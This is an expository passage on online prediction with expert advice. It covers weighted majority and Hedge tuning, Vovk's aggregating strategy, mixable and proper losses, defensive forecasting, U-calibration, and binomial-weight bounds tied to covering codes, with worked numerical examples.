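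Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, show what a randomized learner gains from knowing k in advance. They use the inequality ln(1/β) ≤ (1 − β²)/(2β), which turns the randomized bound into

E ≤ k (1 + β)/(2β) + (ln n)/(1 − β).

Now write β as 1/(1 + s), where s is a positive number still to choose. The right-hand side becomes

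k + ks/2 + (ln n)/s + ln n.

The term ks/2 grows with s, and (ln n)/s shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at s = √(2 ln n / k), and it is then √(2k ln n). So with β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / k)) the learner is certain of

E ≤ k + √(2k ln n) + ln n.

If k is only an upper bound on the best expert's mistakes, the first term becomes the number of mistakes that expert actually makes, and k stays inside the square root.

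For k = 10 this simplified formula gives 20.2, slightly worse than the exact bound at β = 1/2. The recommended β gives a better bound in longer games. With 16 experts and k = 1,000, it is about 0.93 and guarantees at most about 1,077 expected mistakes, compared with 1,392 for β = 1/2. The deterministic algorithm's bound at β = 0.93 is about 2,115 mistakes.

### When the learner does not know k

A learner without a limit on k can use the guess-and-restart scheme from the first section. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tune β to each guess and reset all the weights at each restart.

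If each guess is four times the one before, the square-root term roughly doubles from one phase to the next, so all the earlier phases together add about as much regret as the last one. The regret still grows as √(k ln n), but with a larger constant. *How to Better Use Expert Advice* (Yaroshinsky, El-Yaniv and Seiden, 2004) gives this constant as 3.32 for the scheme of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. A learner that knows k can get √2, or about 1.41, by the derivation above, and 1 if it also replaces the weight share with Vovk's prediction rule.

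Some of the waste comes from resets, which discard what the learner has found out about the experts. Littlestone and Warmuth kept β constant but suggested in closing that raising it slowly might help, especially when the answers are noisy. In *Adaptive and Self-Confident On-Line Learning Algorithms*, Auer and Gentile developed methods that change the tuning smoothly during play, without restarts, and obtained a better constant than doubling does. Yaroshinsky and colleagues credit a 2002 version by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile with a constant of 2.83, the best known until their own work.

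Yaroshinsky and colleagues improved on this in two ways. One of their algorithms still restarts, but it draws a random number before the game and multiplies all its guesses by it. An adversary then can't plan for the best expert's mistakes to stop just past one of the guesses, where the scheme is least efficient, as it could with a fixed series. When each guess is about 4.92 times the one before, the constant for the expected regret falls to 2.49.

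Their other algorithm never restarts. When the best expert's mistake count passes a threshold, the learner raises β and adjusts the weights so that their ratios are what they would have been under the new β from the first round. Suppose A has made ten mistakes and B twelve. Under β = 0.5, A has four times B's weight. If β rises to 0.6, the adjustment reduces the ratio to 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The ranking of the experts stays the same, and all their past mistakes still count. The constant improves as the thresholds get closer together, and is best when the learner adjusts β after almost every mistake by the best expert.

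| Method for unknown k | Constant before √(k ln n) |
|---|---|
| Guess, multiply and restart | 3.32 |
| Gradual change of β (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile) | 2.83 |
| Restarts with randomly scaled guesses | 2.49 |
| Adjusted weights, p equal to the weight share | 3/√2, about 2.12 |
| Adjusted weights, p from Vovk's rule | √2, about 1.41 |

With 16 experts and k = 10,000, √(k ln n) is about 167. The leading term of the regret is then about 553 with ordinary restarts and 235 with adjusted weights and Vovk's rule. These constants apply in the limit of large k, so the smaller terms also matter in a game as short as the running example.

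### Good subgroups, long lists and changing experts

The proof depends only on the starting weight and the weight that must remain at the end, so Littlestone and Warmuth could adapt it to other situations by changing either one.

The simplest case is a pool with several good experts. If s experts make at most k mistakes each, the final weight is at least sβ^k, and ln n in both bounds becomes ln(n/s). If four of the 16 experts in the running example make at most ten mistakes each, then at β = 1/2 the deterministic bound falls from 33.7 to 28.9 and the randomized one from 19.4 to 16.6. The same bounds hold if the four average ten mistakes each. A pool can therefore contain many near-copies of a good expert without harm.

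Unequal starting weights let the learner favour some experts over others. If expert i starts with weight w_i and the total is W, then ln(W/w_i) replaces ln n in the guarantee relative to that expert. For a pool that contains a perfect expert, Littlestone and Warmuth worked out exactly which guarantees this can achieve. Suppose the learner wants to make at most M_i mistakes if expert i is the perfect one, where each M_i is a whole number. If the sum of 2^(−M_i) over all experts is less than 2, starting weights of 2^(−M_i) with β = 0 achieve this. If the sum is 2 or more, and the adversary may choose any pattern of advice, no deterministic learner can. With four experts, limits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are possible, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 is 1.875. The learner follows the expert with the lowest limit among those who have not yet erred. A limit of 1 for all four is impossible, because the sum is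 exactly 2.

The pool of experts can be infinite if their starting weights are unequal and have a finite sum. For example, the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1. With these weights, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times log i plus the mistakes of expert i, for every i at once. No learner can store infinitely many weights, so the algorithm starts with a short list of active experts and lengthens it after its own mistakes. The list grows more slowly when the starting weights shrink faster. At β = 1/2 and after ten mistakes, the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) require 1,562 active experts, while the weights 2^(−i) require only 11. But the faster-shrinking weights give a weaker bound if the good expert is far down the list. If the thousandth expert is perfect, the bound is about 2,400 mistakes with the weights 2^(−i) and about 50 with the weights 1/(i(i + 1)).

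Such lists suit a pool of copies of one program with different settings. Littlestone and Warmuth set the unknown parameter to 1 in the first copy, 2 in the second, then 4, 8 and so on, so one copy is always within a factor of two of the best setting.

A harder problem arises when no single expert is good for the whole game. Suppose that, of two experts, A is right and B is wrong for 100 rounds, and then they switch roles. A learner that updates in every round with β = 1/2 has by then cut B's weight to 2^(−100), so it makes at least 100 more mistakes before B's weight catches up with A's. Littlestone and Warmuth prevent this by having the learner reduce an expert's weight only if it exceeds γ/n of the current total, where γ is a fixed number below 1/2. With γ = 1/4, B's weight stops falling at 1/8, and after the switch the learner makes at most four mistakes before it follows B.

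The guarantee then applies separately to every stretch of the game. With 16 experts, β = 1/2 and γ = 1/20, the learner makes at most about 25 mistakes per stretch, plus 2.7 for every mistake by that stretch's best expert. Ordinary weighted majority makes at most 9.6 mistakes, plus 2.4 for every mistake by the best expert over the whole game, so the floor is worthwhile only if the best expert changes. The learner does not need to know how many stretches there are or when they begin.

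Finally, the experts may forecast any number between 0 and 1. If an expert forecasts x and the answer is y, the learner multiplies the expert's weight by any factor between β^|x − y| and 1 − (1 − β)|x − y|. For β = 1/2, an expert who forecast 0.7 when the answer was 1 keeps between 81 and 85 per cent of its weight. If the learner has to guess 0 or 1, it compares the weighted average of the forecasts with 1/2. Otherwise it announces the average itself. The two earlier bounds hold with k as the best expert's total loss. When the learner announces the average, the answers may also lie between 0 and 1.

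### Hedge: the same update for any bounded loss

Freund and Schapire begin with a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed sum among them, and he wants to lose little more than if he had given all of it to the luckiest friend from the start. Their algorithm, Hedge, puts a share p_i on each of n options, and the shares add up to 1. Option i then incurs a loss ℓ_i between 0 and 1, and the learner loses the average of these losses, weighted by the shares. Hedge sets the shares in proportion to the weights and updates each weight by

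w_i → w_i × β^ℓ_i.

At β = 1/2, an option that loses 1 keeps half its weight, one that loses 0.5 keeps about 71 per cent, and one that loses nothing keeps all of it. If every loss is 0 or 1, this is the randomized weighted majority algorithm. The proof needs one extra step, the inequality β^r ≤ 1 − (1 − β)r for r between 0 and 1. It ensures that the total weight still falls by at least a fraction (1 − β) times the learner's loss, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

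The bound therefore also applies to problems whose answers are not yes or no. Freund and Schapire apply it to guessing the next letter of a text and to repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, where a tie counts as half a loss. With one option for each possible move, the learner's average loss per round exceeds that of the best fixed move by at most an amount of order √((ln n)/T). Over many rounds, then, no opponent can keep the learner's average loss much above the value of the game, and against a weak opponent the loss may be lower than that value.

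The same paper introduced AdaBoost, a method for combining many crude classification rules into an accurate one. AdaBoost assigns weights to the training examples, and each new rule has to do well on the examples that currently carry the most weight. For a yes-or-no problem, if every rule misclassifies examples carrying 40 per cent of the total weight, the combined rule's error on the training data after 300 rules is at most e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent.

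Later papers usually write β as e^(−η) and call η the learning rate. A higher learning rate means a smaller β and heavier penalties. If the learner knows the number of rounds T, it can tune η to T instead of to k. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a regret of at most √(2T ln n) this way, and a more careful analysis in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) halves the bound. For a learner that does not know T, *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) describes a version whose learning rate in round t is proportional to 1/√t. Its regret is of order √(T ln n) at every T, so it needs no restarts. The variant AdaHedge, from *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), sets the rate from the losses seen so far and has regret of order √(k ln n) without knowing k.

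These guarantees are pessimistic on easy data. If the losses are random and one option is better than every other by an average of Δ per round, Hedge with a falling learning rate has regret of order (ln n)/Δ, according to *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025). This regret does not grow with the number of rounds. Choosing the option with the smallest loss so far can also do very well on such data, but an adversary can make it perform very badly.

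Hedge is general, but it fixes its shares before the losses arrive and without using the options' recommendations, so in the guessing game it is a proper learner. Freund and Schapire prove that no learner restricted in this way can improve on both of Hedge's constants at once. If such a learner guarantees a loss of at most ck + a ln n for every number of options n, then for each β between 0 and 1, either c is at least ln(1/β)/(1 − β) or a is at least 1/(1 − β).

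Their proof uses a game in which exactly one of K components is wrong in each round, and the learner must spread its weight over all of them. The adversary picks a component that carries at least 1/K of the weight. When K is large, the learner can keep its loss in each round very small, and for small losses, replacing 1 − x with e^(−x) in the proof of the upper bound barely loosens the bound. The result concerns pools of every size, so a better bound is still possible when n is fixed and small. With 16 experts, one of them perfect, the best proper learner loses 2.38, while Hedge's bound with β = 0 is ln 16, or 2.77.

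In the guessing game, a learner that hears the advice first can avoid many of these small losses by siding outright with a large majority, just as it can when one expert is perfect. Vovk's rule does this, and its bound is k ln(1/β) + ln n divided by 2 ln(2/(1 + β)), while Hedge's bound is the same numerator divided by 1 − β. At β = 1/2, Hedge's bound is about 15 per cent higher than Vovk's. The excess falls to zero as β approaches 1, and at β = 0 it is the 39 per cent by which proper learners fall short when one expert is perfect and n is large.

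## Vovk's aggregating strategy

The randomized learner of the previous section announces the share of the weight behind answer 1. Vovk's learner keeps the same weights but chooses p differently. It first works out how much weight each possible answer would destroy, and then picks a p whose loss stays in proportion to that amount under either answer. *Aggregating strategies* introduced the method for general decision problems, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse a family of such rules for the guessing game. One round goes like this:

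1. The learner finds r, the share of the total weight on experts who say 1.
2. It computes the fraction of the weight that would survive each answer. If the answer is 0, the experts who said 1 keep a fraction β of their weight, so 1 − (1 − β)r of the total survives. If the answer is 1, the surviving fraction is 1 − (1 − β)(1 − r).
3. It measures the two possible drops on a logarithmic scale, as D₀ = −ln(1 − (1 − β)r) and D₁ = −ln(1 − (1 − β)(1 − r)).
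4. It announces any p with p ≤ C × D₀ and 1 − p ≤ C × D₁, where C is a constant still to find.
5. When the answer comes, it multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by β.

Over the game, the drops in the logarithm of the total weight add up to ln n minus the logarithm of the final total weight. The best expert alone has weight β^k at the end, so this sum is at most ln n + k ln(1/β). If step 4 succeeds in every round, the learner's expected mistakes are at most C(ln n + k ln(1/β)), so a smaller C gives a better bound.

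Step 4 succeeds when the lower limit on p, 1 − C × D₁, does not exceed the upper limit, C × D₀. That requires C × (D₀ + D₁) ≥ 1. The two surviving fractions always add up to 1 + β, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. D₀ + D₁ is therefore smallest when r = 1/2, where both fractions are (1 + β)/2 and the sum of the drops is 2 ln(2/(1 + β)). An evenly split vote is the worst case, and it fixes C at 1/(2 ln(2/(1 + β))). The guarantee is

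E ≤ (k ln(1/β) + ln n) / (2 ln(2/(1 + β))).

The coefficient of k in this bound is c = ln(1/β) / (2 ln(2/(1 + β))), which is about 1.20 at β = 1/2. The bound is then 1.20k + 1.74 ln n, or about 16.9 expected mistakes in the running example, compared with 19.4 for guessing in proportion to weight. The best β for this example, about 0.43, lowers the bound only to 16.7.

The bound is exactly half the one for deterministic weighted majority, and the rounding argument in the first section explains why. Step 4 puts p on the same side of 1/2 as r, so rounding p gives the weighted majority vote, which makes at most twice as many mistakes as Vovk's strategy makes in expectation. According to Filmus and colleagues, Vovk's results imply that, for large n or k, the best randomized learner makes about half as many mistakes as the best deterministic one. At β = 0 the bound is log₄ n, and the argument is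 the one about an allowance for a perfect expert.

For a learner that knows k, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an explicit β. With z = √(ln n / k), they set β = 1/(1 + 2z + z²/ln 2) and obtain

E ≤ k + √(k ln n) + ½ log₂ n.

With 16 experts and k = 1,000, this is about 1,055, while the weight-share learner's guarantee was 1,077.

### The permitted range, and guessing in proportion to weight

Step 4 usually leaves some choice of p. Vovk uses p = D₀/(D₀ + D₁), which always satisfies both conditions. Here are the limits for β = 1/2.

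| Share r | Lowest permitted p | Highest permitted p | Vovk's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.750 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.875 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When r is at least 7/8, the learner may guess 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also suggest a straight line through the middle of the range. At β = 1/2 its slope is about 1.16, so the learner's prediction is about 16 per cent further from one half than r is, up to the limits of 0 and 1.

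A learner that guesses in proportion to weight sets p = r, which is below the lowest permitted value for every majority that is not unanimous. This leads to extra mistakes when small minorities err one after another. Suppose 16 experts start with equal weights, and a different one dissents and is wrong in each of 15 rounds. The dissenter never has more than a ninth of the weight. A learner at the top of the permitted range sides with the majority every time and makes no mistakes. The proportional learner errs in each round with probability equal to the dissenter's share of the weight, so its expected total is 1.24 mistakes.

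If the first dissenter had been right, the learner predicting at the top of the range would have lost a full point in that round. The total weight would have fallen from 16 to 8.5, and C times the drop in its natural logarithm is 1.10, which is more than the learner's loss.

On an ordinary sequence the two rules perform almost equally well. In the six-round game of the previous section, Vovk's rule gives 2.98 expected mistakes and the proportional rule gives 2.995. Vovk's rule improves the guarantee because it protects the learner against an adversary that exploits the weakness of the proportional rule.

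### The same steps for any loss

Nothing in the method requires yes-or-no advice or the loss |y − p|. For any loss function, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by β raised to that expert's loss. Before predicting, it computes for each possible answer y

G(y) = log_β (the sum over experts of weight share × β^(that expert's loss if the answer is y)).

G(y) is a kind of average of the experts' losses, and it is never above the ordinary weighted average. The learner then looks for a prediction that loses at most c × G(y), whatever y is. In a thesis on online prediction, Kalnishkan writes c(β) for the smallest c that works for all weights and all advice, and derives the general guarantee: the learner's total loss is at most

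c(β) × (the best expert's total loss) + (c(β)/ln(1/β)) × ln n.

An even split among the experts shows where c(β) comes from under the loss |y − p|. Suppose β = 1/2, and experts with half the total weight predict 1 while the rest predict 0. Whether the outcome is 0 or 1, the experts' weighted average loss is 0.5, but G is only 0.415. No prediction p loses less than 0.5 under both outcomes, so the learner needs c = 0.5/0.415, which is again 1.20. Weighted majority must guess 0 or 1 outright, so it loses a full point in the worse case and needs a c twice as large.

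Vovk proved in 1998 that no other way of combining experts does better than the aggregating algorithm across pools of all sizes. Suppose a learner guarantees, for every pool size n, a loss of at most c times the best expert's loss plus a ln n. Kalnishkan reports that, for some β, the aggregating algorithm then has constants at least as good as both c and a. As with Hedge's constants, better bounds may still be possible when the pool has a small, fixed size.

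*An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation* (2024) uses a change of variables to adapt Vovk's algorithm to losses that are not simply summed, but totalled by transforming each loss, adding the results, and reversing the transformation on the sum.

### Logarithmic loss and Bayes' rule

The coefficient c(β) is never below 1, because when all experts agree, no learner can guarantee a smaller loss than theirs. A loss function is mixable if c(β) equals 1 for some β below 1. For such a loss function, the learner's total loss is at most the best expert's total loss plus ln n / ln(1/β). This bound on the regret does not depend on the length of the game or the best expert's loss.

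Logarithmic loss is the simplest case. A forecast p has a loss of −ln p if the answer is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. Kalnishkan explains it through a gambler who starts with a pound. In every round the gambler splits all the remaining money between the two answers according to the forecast, and keeps only the part on the right one. The total loss is the negative logarithm of the money left.

Under logarithmic loss with β = 1/e, β raised to an expert's loss is the probability that the expert gave to the actual answer, so the update multiplies each weight by this probability. This is Bayes' rule, with the starting weights as prior probabilities. G(1) is the negative logarithm of the weighted average forecast, and that average is the only p that meets the conditions for both answers. If two experts with equal weights forecast 0.8 and 0.4, the learner announces 0.6. If the answer is then 1,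 the weights become two to one in favour of the first expert. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with the observation that the aggregating algorithm reduces to Bayesian mixtures under this loss.

The regret is at most ln n. In terms of the gambler, a learner with 16 experts always ends with at least a sixteenth of the best expert's wealth. This is the scheme of DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman, which *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* calls Bayesian merging. The guarantee is useless for experts who announce only 0 or 1, because these forecasts express certainty and an expert's first mistake therefore brings infinite loss.

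The weights also have a Bayesian interpretation under |y − p|. Suppose someone believes that one expert, chosen at random at the start, always announces the truth, but that noise flips each answer with probability β/(1 + β), or 1/3 for β = 1/2, before anyone sees it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that each expert's share of the weight is the probability this person assigns to that expert being the chosen one. But a Bayesian would then predict the more likely answer with certainty, so at r = 3/4 they would choose p = 1, while the table allows at most 0.82. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that the Bayesian prediction performs badly in the worst case, so Vovk's learner updates its weights as a Bayesian would but chooses p differently.

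### Squared loss

Under squared loss, a forecast p loses (y − p)², and the loss is mixable with β = e^(−2), or about 0.135. The regret is at most ½ ln n, which is 1.39 for 16 experts. An even split between two opposed experts shows why this loss is easier than |y − p|. One expert loses 0 and the other loses 1, so at this β their G is 0.283 under either answer. A learner that announces 1/2 loses only 0.25. Squaring shrinks moderate errors, so the learner can hedge with any p between 0.47 and 0.53 and still keep its loss below G.

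Averaging the forecasts no longer works at this β. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994), in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, give two cases with the same average and incompatible requirements:

- One expert forecasts 0 with 2/7 of the weight and another 0.7 with 5/7. The average is 0.5, but the learner must announce at least 0.52.
- One expert forecasts 0.3 with 5/7 of the weight and another 1 with 2/7. The average is again 0.5, but the learner must announce at most 0.48.

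The learner has to compute G(0) and G(1) and choose p between 1 − √G(1) and √G(0). It can use the plain average instead if it penalizes experts more gently, with β = e^(−1/2), but its bound then rises to 2 ln n. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* mentions that computation can be made simpler this way at the expense of a constant factor in the bound.

Haussler and colleagues find that the constant in the regret bound improves from ½ to about 0.41 if the experts predict only 0 or 1 while the learner may predict any value from 0 to 1. Kalnishkan shows that the constant is w²/2 when answers and forecasts range over an interval of width w, so the regret bound is 50 ln n for temperatures that vary over ten degrees.

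### Why |y − p| is not mixable

We can see the difference if we plot each forecast as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its loss if the answer is 0 and whose vertical coordinate is its loss if the answer is 1. Under |y − p|, the forecasts form the straight segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). We then replace each coordinate x by β^x, so that small losses become large numbers. Computing G now amounts to taking an ordinary average of the experts' points. The loss is mixable with this β if such an average never lies farther out than the curve of available forecasts, because some forecast is then at least as good as the average under both answers.

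Under logarithmic loss with β = 1/e, the curve is a straight line, and averages of its points stay on it. Squared loss with β = e^(−2) gives a curve that bulges outward, so averages of its points fall inside it. Under |y − p| the two losses add up to 1, so the transformed coordinates multiply to β and the curve is a hyperbola that sags inward. For every β below 1, the average of any two of its points lies beyond the curve. As β approaches 1, the hyperbola flattens and c approaches 1 without reaching it, while the coefficient of ln n grows without limit. Forbidding randomized predictions does not help, because, as *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) notes, plain error counting is not mixable at any rate either.

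Haussler and colleagues use a randomized adversary to prove that every learner's regret must grow. The aggregating algorithm's failure to keep c at 1 does not by itself prove this. In a simple version of their adversary, the answers are fair coin tosses, and in each round every expert randomly announces either ½ + h or ½ − h. The learner can do no better than to announce ½.

Under squared loss, the learner loses ¼ per round. Each expert loses ¼ + h² on average, so over T rounds it falls behind by about Th². But luck shifts each expert's total up or down, and for the luckiest of n experts the gain is about h√(2T ln n) when n and T are large. The best expert therefore beats the learner by about

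h√(2T ln n) − Th².

Increasing h lets the best expert gain more by luck, but it also raises every expert's expected loss. The lead is greatest when h = √(ln n / (2T)), where it equals ½ ln n, the same as the upper bound. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the experts announce about 0.512 or 0.488.

Under the absolute loss |y − p|, an expert who announces ½ + h or ½ − h loses ½ on average, whatever h is. The penalty Th² disappears, so the adversary can set h = ½, which makes each expert's advice a plain yes or no. The luckiest expert's lead is then about √(T ln n / 2), which grows without limit as the game gets longer.

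### Which losses allow which rate

Haussler and colleagues turn the comparison into a test for other losses. Write L₀(p) and L₁(p) for the loss of forecast p when the answer is 0 and 1, and use primes for derivatives. Their test uses the ratio

R(p) = (L₀′ L₁′² − L₁′ L₀′²) / (L₀′ L₁″ − L₁′ L₀″).

They assume that both losses are smooth, that a fully confident forecast has zero loss when it is correct, and that the loss rises as the forecast moves away from the outcome. If the denominator is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1 and R has a finite supremum, that supremum is the best possible constant in front of ln n, up to terms that vanish for large n and T. For squared loss, the numerator is 8p(1 − p) and the denominator is 4, so R = 2p(1 − p), whose maximum is ½.

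| Loss | Cost of p when the answer is 1 | Best constant | Bound with 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − p)² | 1/2 | 1.39 |
| Hellinger | 1 − √p | 1/√2, about 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Logarithmic | −ln p | 1 | 2.77 |
| Absolute, \|y − p\| | 1 − p | none | grows as √T |

The constants are not a ranking of the losses, because each loss has its own scale.

For |y − p| the denominator is zero everywhere. Haussler and colleagues connect its sign to forecasting a coin of known bias. If the denominator is positive, exactly one forecast has the lowest expected loss for each bias. Under |y − p| all forecasts are equally good for a fair coin, so an adversary can give its experts different forecasts without raising their expected loss, and one of them will do better than the others by chance. If the denominator is negative somewhere, or zero over an interval, the regret must grow at least in proportion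 to √(T ln n). If the denominator is zero only at isolated points, Haussler and colleagues' lower bound grows slightly more slowly.

The test does not cover some losses because the denominator is positive but R has no upper limit. One family of these includes the loss that equals 1/p − 1 when the answer is 1 and 1/(1 − p) − 1 when it is 0. Haussler and colleagues had no upper or lower bound for it. Its two possible values always multiply to 1, and Kalnishkan shows that for this curve c(β) is infinite at every β. By Vovk's optimality theorem, no learner can then guarantee a loss of at most a fixed multiple of the best expert's loss plus a fixed multiple of ln n.

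### One forecast for several losses

So far the learner has known the loss function in advance, but in practice a forecaster may not know how users will score its forecasts. Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, let each expert evaluate both itself and the learner with its own loss function. They require each loss to be mixable and proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by announcing the probability it believes. Logarithmic and squared loss are proper, while the loss |y − p| is neither mixable nor proper.

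Under these conditions the learner's regret against each expert, measured by that expert's own loss function, is no larger than the ordinary bound for that loss. If the guarantee must hold against all n experts under each of M losses, ln n in the bound becomes ln(nM). With 16 experts and two losses, the bound rises from 2.77 to 3.47 for logarithmic loss and from 1.39 to 1.73 for squared loss. Chernov and Vovk found the result surprising and left open whether the extra ln M is necessary.

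Defensive forecasting gives each pair of an expert and a loss a score of e^(ηd), where d is the learner's total loss minus the expert's under that loss function, and η is ln(1/β) for a β at which the loss is mixable. All scores start at 1, and the learner chooses p so that the average score does not rise under either answer. The average therefore never exceeds 1, so no score can exceed nM, the number of pairs, and no regret can exceed ln(nM)/η.

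Such a p exists because the losses are proper as well as mixable. For any p, if the answer were 1 with probability p, each score would on average stay level or fall. This holds for every loss at the same p, so it also holds for the average score. The learner looks for a p at which the average score would change by the same amount under both answers. That change cannot be positive. If no p makes the two changes equal, the learner can announce 0 or 1, and the average score will not rise under either answer.

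According to *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, by Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, defensive forecasting and the aggregating algorithm give the same guarantees and even the same predictions when there is a single loss function. The method also allows experts to skip rounds. An expert's weight stays the same when it skips a round; otherwise it rises if the expert did better than the learner and falls if it did worse. Each expert's guarantee then covers the rounds in which it made a prediction.

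In U-calibration, the forecaster must have low regret under every bounded proper loss at once, including the losses of users it knows nothing about, but it competes only with the best single forecast repeated in every round. Earlier algorithms achieved regret of order √T for all these losses. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that those algorithms have regret of that order even under squared loss, where announcing the average of past answers has regret of order ln T. If the answer is always 0, one of them announces 1 with probability at least 0.12 in each of the first √T rounds after round 1. Over a million rounds, its expected regret under squared loss is at least 119.

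The plain average is unsafe for users who choose 1 if the forecast is above one half and 0 otherwise. An adversary can keep the average near one half and always reveal the opposite of the user's choice, so that such a user errs in every round. The forecaster therefore has to add noise, and must decide how much.

For yes-or-no answers, Frongillo and colleagues add noise to the average, with a variance of about 1/t in round t. This adds at most about 16 to the total squared loss over a million rounds and still keeps the regret at order √T for every bounded proper loss. With more than two possible answers, ordinary noise could produce negative probabilities, so they draw the forecast from a small ellipsoid around the average, within the permitted region. That version has regret of order ln T for every smooth bounded proper loss and, up to logarithmic factors, √T for other bounded proper losses.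 The adversary in their basic model fixes all the answers in advance, whereas the adversary in the guessing game sees each p before it answers.

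## The fewest mistakes possible when the best expert's mistakes are bounded

In the running example, with 16 experts, the best of which makes at most ten mistakes, weighted majority makes at most 33 mistakes and Vovk's strategy at most 16.7 in expectation. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 24, and no randomized learner fewer than 12. Weighted majority and Vovk's strategy use k only to choose β. A learner that uses k in every round can do better, because it can count the ways each expert could make its remaining mistakes.

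### Binomial weights

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues built a deterministic learner of this kind in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies* (1994; journal version 1996). They did so by turning the problem into one with a perfect expert.

Suppose first that the game lasts T rounds. The learner can replace each expert with a set of variants, one for each set of at most k rounds. Each variant copies the expert's advice except in its chosen rounds, where it predicts the opposite. If an expert errs at most k times, the variant that reverses exactly those mistakes is always right, so the learner can run the halving algorithm on the variants. Let C(q, i) be the number of ways to choose i rounds out of q, and let S(q, k) = C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + ... + C(q, k). There are n × S(T, k) variants, so the learner makes at most log₂ (n × S(T, k)) mistakes.

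This bound grows with T, but a second trick removes T altogether. Halving keeps its guarantee if it drops variants only in rounds where its own guess is wrong. The rounds in which the learner is right then don't matter, and the variants need to differ only in the rounds where it errs. Define

D(n, k) = the largest q for which n × S(q, k) ≥ 2^q.

Let D be this number. Each expert gets S(D + 1, k) variants, one for each way of placing at most k mistakes among the learner's first D + 1 mistakes. Every mistake by the learner removes at least half of the remaining variants. After D + 1 mistakes, at most n × S(D + 1, k)/2^(D + 1) variants would remain, which is less than 1 by the definition of D. But one variant of the best expert always remains, so the learner makes at most D mistakes.

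The learner never has to list the variants. Suppose it has made m mistakes so far, and an expert was also wrong in j of those rounds. Then S(D − m, k − j) of the expert's remaining variants follow its advice in the next round, and S(D − m, k − j − 1) reverse it. The learner adds up these votes over all experts and guesses the answer with more votes.

A game has three experts, A, B and C, one of whom makes at most one mistake. D is 3, because 3 × 4 = 12 is at least 2³ while 3 × 5 = 15 is less than 2⁴. In every round, A and B predict 1 and C predicts 0.

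| Learner's mistakes so far | Variants of A, B, C | Votes for 1 | Votes for 0 | Guess | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | | | | |

C has now used up its one permitted mistake, and the learner can follow it safely from here on.

In the running example, S(29, 10) is 36,519,556, and 16 times that is about 584 million, which exceeds 2²⁹ (about 537 million). For q = 30, the product is about 848 million, which is less than 2³⁰ (about 1,074 million). D(16, 10) is therefore 29, four fewer than the guarantee for weighted majority.

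Weighted majority multiplies an expert's weight by the same β after every mistake, whereas binomial weights penalize a mistake more heavily the fewer the expert has left. At the start of the running example, an expert who errs when the learner errs ends up with about 45 per cent of the weight of an expert who was right. Once the learner has made 15 mistakes, this ratio is 77 per cent for experts with two earlier mistakes and 14 per cent for experts with eight. An eleventh mistake reduces an expert's weight to zero. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that D is at most the weighted majority bound for every β, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

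The size of D depends on how k compares with log₂ n. Filmus and colleagues give these approximations:

| Case | D(n, k) is roughly |
|---|---|
| k much smaller than log₂ n | log₂ n + k log₂((log₂ n)/k) |
| k equal to log₂ n | 4.4k |
| k much larger than log₂ n | 2k + 2√(k ln n) |

The middle line is a limit for large k. With 1,024 experts and k = 10, D is 40.

### How close D comes to the deterministic optimum

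An adversary can force many mistakes by fixing the experts' advice in advance. Suppose it gives each expert a string of q answers, chosen so that every possible string of q answers differs from some expert's string in at most k places. Coding theorists call such a collection a covering code. The adversary can then contradict a deterministic learner in all q rounds, because some expert will have made at most k mistakes whatever the correct answers are.

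The 16 strings of the Hamming code, each seven digits long, have this property for k = 1. Every seven-digit string is either in the code or differs in one place from exactly one string in the code. D(16, 1) is also 7, because 16 × 8 = 2⁷. The best deterministic guarantee with 16 experts, when the best expert makes at most one mistake, is therefore seven mistakes.

Such perfect codes are rare. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a random construction to show that good enough codes always exist, so the ratio between D and the deterministic optimum approaches 1 as n or k grows. The difference does not always vanish, though. With three experts, the best deterministic learner makes at most 2k + 1 mistakes, which is 21 for k = 10, while D(3, 10) is 23.

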